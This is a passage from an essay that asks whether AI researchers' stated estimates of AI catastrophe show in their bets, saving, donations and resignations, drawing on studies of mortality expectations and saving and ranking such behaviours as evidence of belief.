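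This is a much better measure of belief than $100 from Caplan, because the sums are large and the winners will be alive to spend them, but it measures belief in AI's power rather than in catastrophe. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a similar wager, in which Karnofsky wins $5,000 if AI transforms the world economy by the end of 2044. Karnofsky hadn't decided whether the changes would be dramatically good or bad, and the bet doesn't require him to decide.

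### Whether expecting to die changes saving

These tests all assume that people who expect to die earlier spend more and save less. The evidence for this is stronger for individual illness than for shared disasters.

During the Cold War, the economist Joel Slemrod compared American saving over time with the Doomsday Clock, on which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* shows how close it thinks the world is to catastrophe. He found that Americans saved less when the clock stood nearer to midnight. In a later comparison of countries, people saved less where more of them thought a world war was likely. But the clock has moved only a few times, and countries differ in many ways besides their fear of war. Chow and colleagues, who reviewed the small set of Cold War studies, think research on disasters is a severely limited guide to extinction, partly because a disaster with survivors can lead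 people to save more as a precaution.

The most detailed study of ordinary expectations is *YOLO*, for which Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019) asked nearly 5,000 Americans aged 28, 38, 48, 58, 68 or 78 how likely they were to live another one, two, five or ten years. Young people were too pessimistic. An early version of the paper reports that the average 28-year-old man put his chance of surviving the next five years at 92.8 percent, when the true figure was 99.4, so he thought he was about twelve times as likely to die as he really was. The more pessimistic people were compared with the actuarial tables, the more likely they were to save nothing. After allowing for income and education, this link was at least as large as the one between saving and financial knowledge.

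They then put these beliefs into a standard model of how people save over a lifetime. In the published version, the young save 26 percent less than they would if they knew their true chances, but in an earlier version the shortfall at retirement was only 10 percent. Both figures come from the model, and the survey alone can't show whether pessimism causes people to save less or whether people with disorderly lives are both pessimistic and short of money.

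The 28-year-olds' estimate of a 7.2 percent chance of dying within five years is higher, per year, than Hubinger's 10 percent within ten. Yet millions of young men who would give that answer open pension accounts, train for careers and plan families, and nobody accuses them of lying. Half of the respondents received the true survival rates, but their answers barely differed from everyone else's. People apparently don't revise such beliefs much when given a number, so it would be odd to expect an AI researcher to reorganise her finances each time she revised her own estimate.

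A diagnosis has clearer effects. Chow and colleagues cite research on people who carry the gene for Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder. Carriers who found out earlier in life were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college than those who found out later. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment reached some places sooner than others, and researchers found that people who could expect to live longer as a result saved more and spent more on education. After an experiment there corrected people's overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live, they invested more in farming and livestock.

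These designs are stronger than Slemrod's because they compare otherwise similar people who learned the news, or got the treatment, at different times. But a carrier of the Huntington's gene has a test result about her own body and expects years of disability before she dies, while an AI researcher has an argument that many of her colleagues reject. Patients with only months to live are also a poor comparison, because they may keep saving to leave something to their children. Somebody who expects extinction expects no heirs to survive, so she has even less reason to save than a dying parent.

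People can change important decisions when they are convinced that they themselves will die soon. If a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 90 percent but behaves exactly like her neighbours, we have a real reason to doubt that she believes it, although she may just be following custom. A researcher who says 10 percent should behave so much like her neighbours that we couldn't tell the difference from her savings.

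### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks private choices and career moves, from best to worst, by how well each separates belief in a serious risk of AI catastrophe from other motives. The order is a judgement, because nobody has measured how often people with different estimates of that risk make these choices.

| Behaviour | What else could explain it |
|---|---|
| Giving up a large sum, relative to one's wealth, to leave and warn others | Anger at the employer, or a hope of fame |
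| Privately giving much of one's income to reduce AI risk | The customs of one's friends, or great concern about a small risk |
| Taking out large, expensive loans to spend before the end | Impatience, or a need for cash |
| Saving nothing for retirement for many years | Expecting AI to make everyone rich, or extravagance |
| Leaving capabilities research without giving up much | Burnout, or a better offer |
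| Buying put options every year | Fear of an ordinary crash or an AI bubble |
| Betting on explosive growth, or holding AI shares | Optimism about AI |
| Staying in the job and paying into a pension | Almost anything |

The first two choices rank highest because optimists have no reason to make them. Someone who expects AI to make everyone rich might stop saving, but would be unlikely to give up stock to warn people about AI. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's agreement belongs in the first row. So does Jacob Coxon's departure two months before his shares vested, though his sacrifice is harder to measure. Henry's donations belong in the second row. They show that he takes the risk seriously, but not that he thinks the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent, since a very generous person might give as much to prevent a 1 percent risk.

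The order would be different for evidence against belief. Most sincere people never do any of the things in the first three rows, so we learn little when a particular researcher doesn't. Ordinary saving, now at the bottom of the table, would be among the best evidence that someone who claims a 99 percent chance of catastrophe doesn't believe it.

Even people who think catastrophe is very likely don't agree that someone who believes this should resign. According to Gioino, Coxon contacted Soares a day or two before quitting, and Soares advised him to consider organising his colleagues instead. Soares is now very glad that Coxon ignored the advice.
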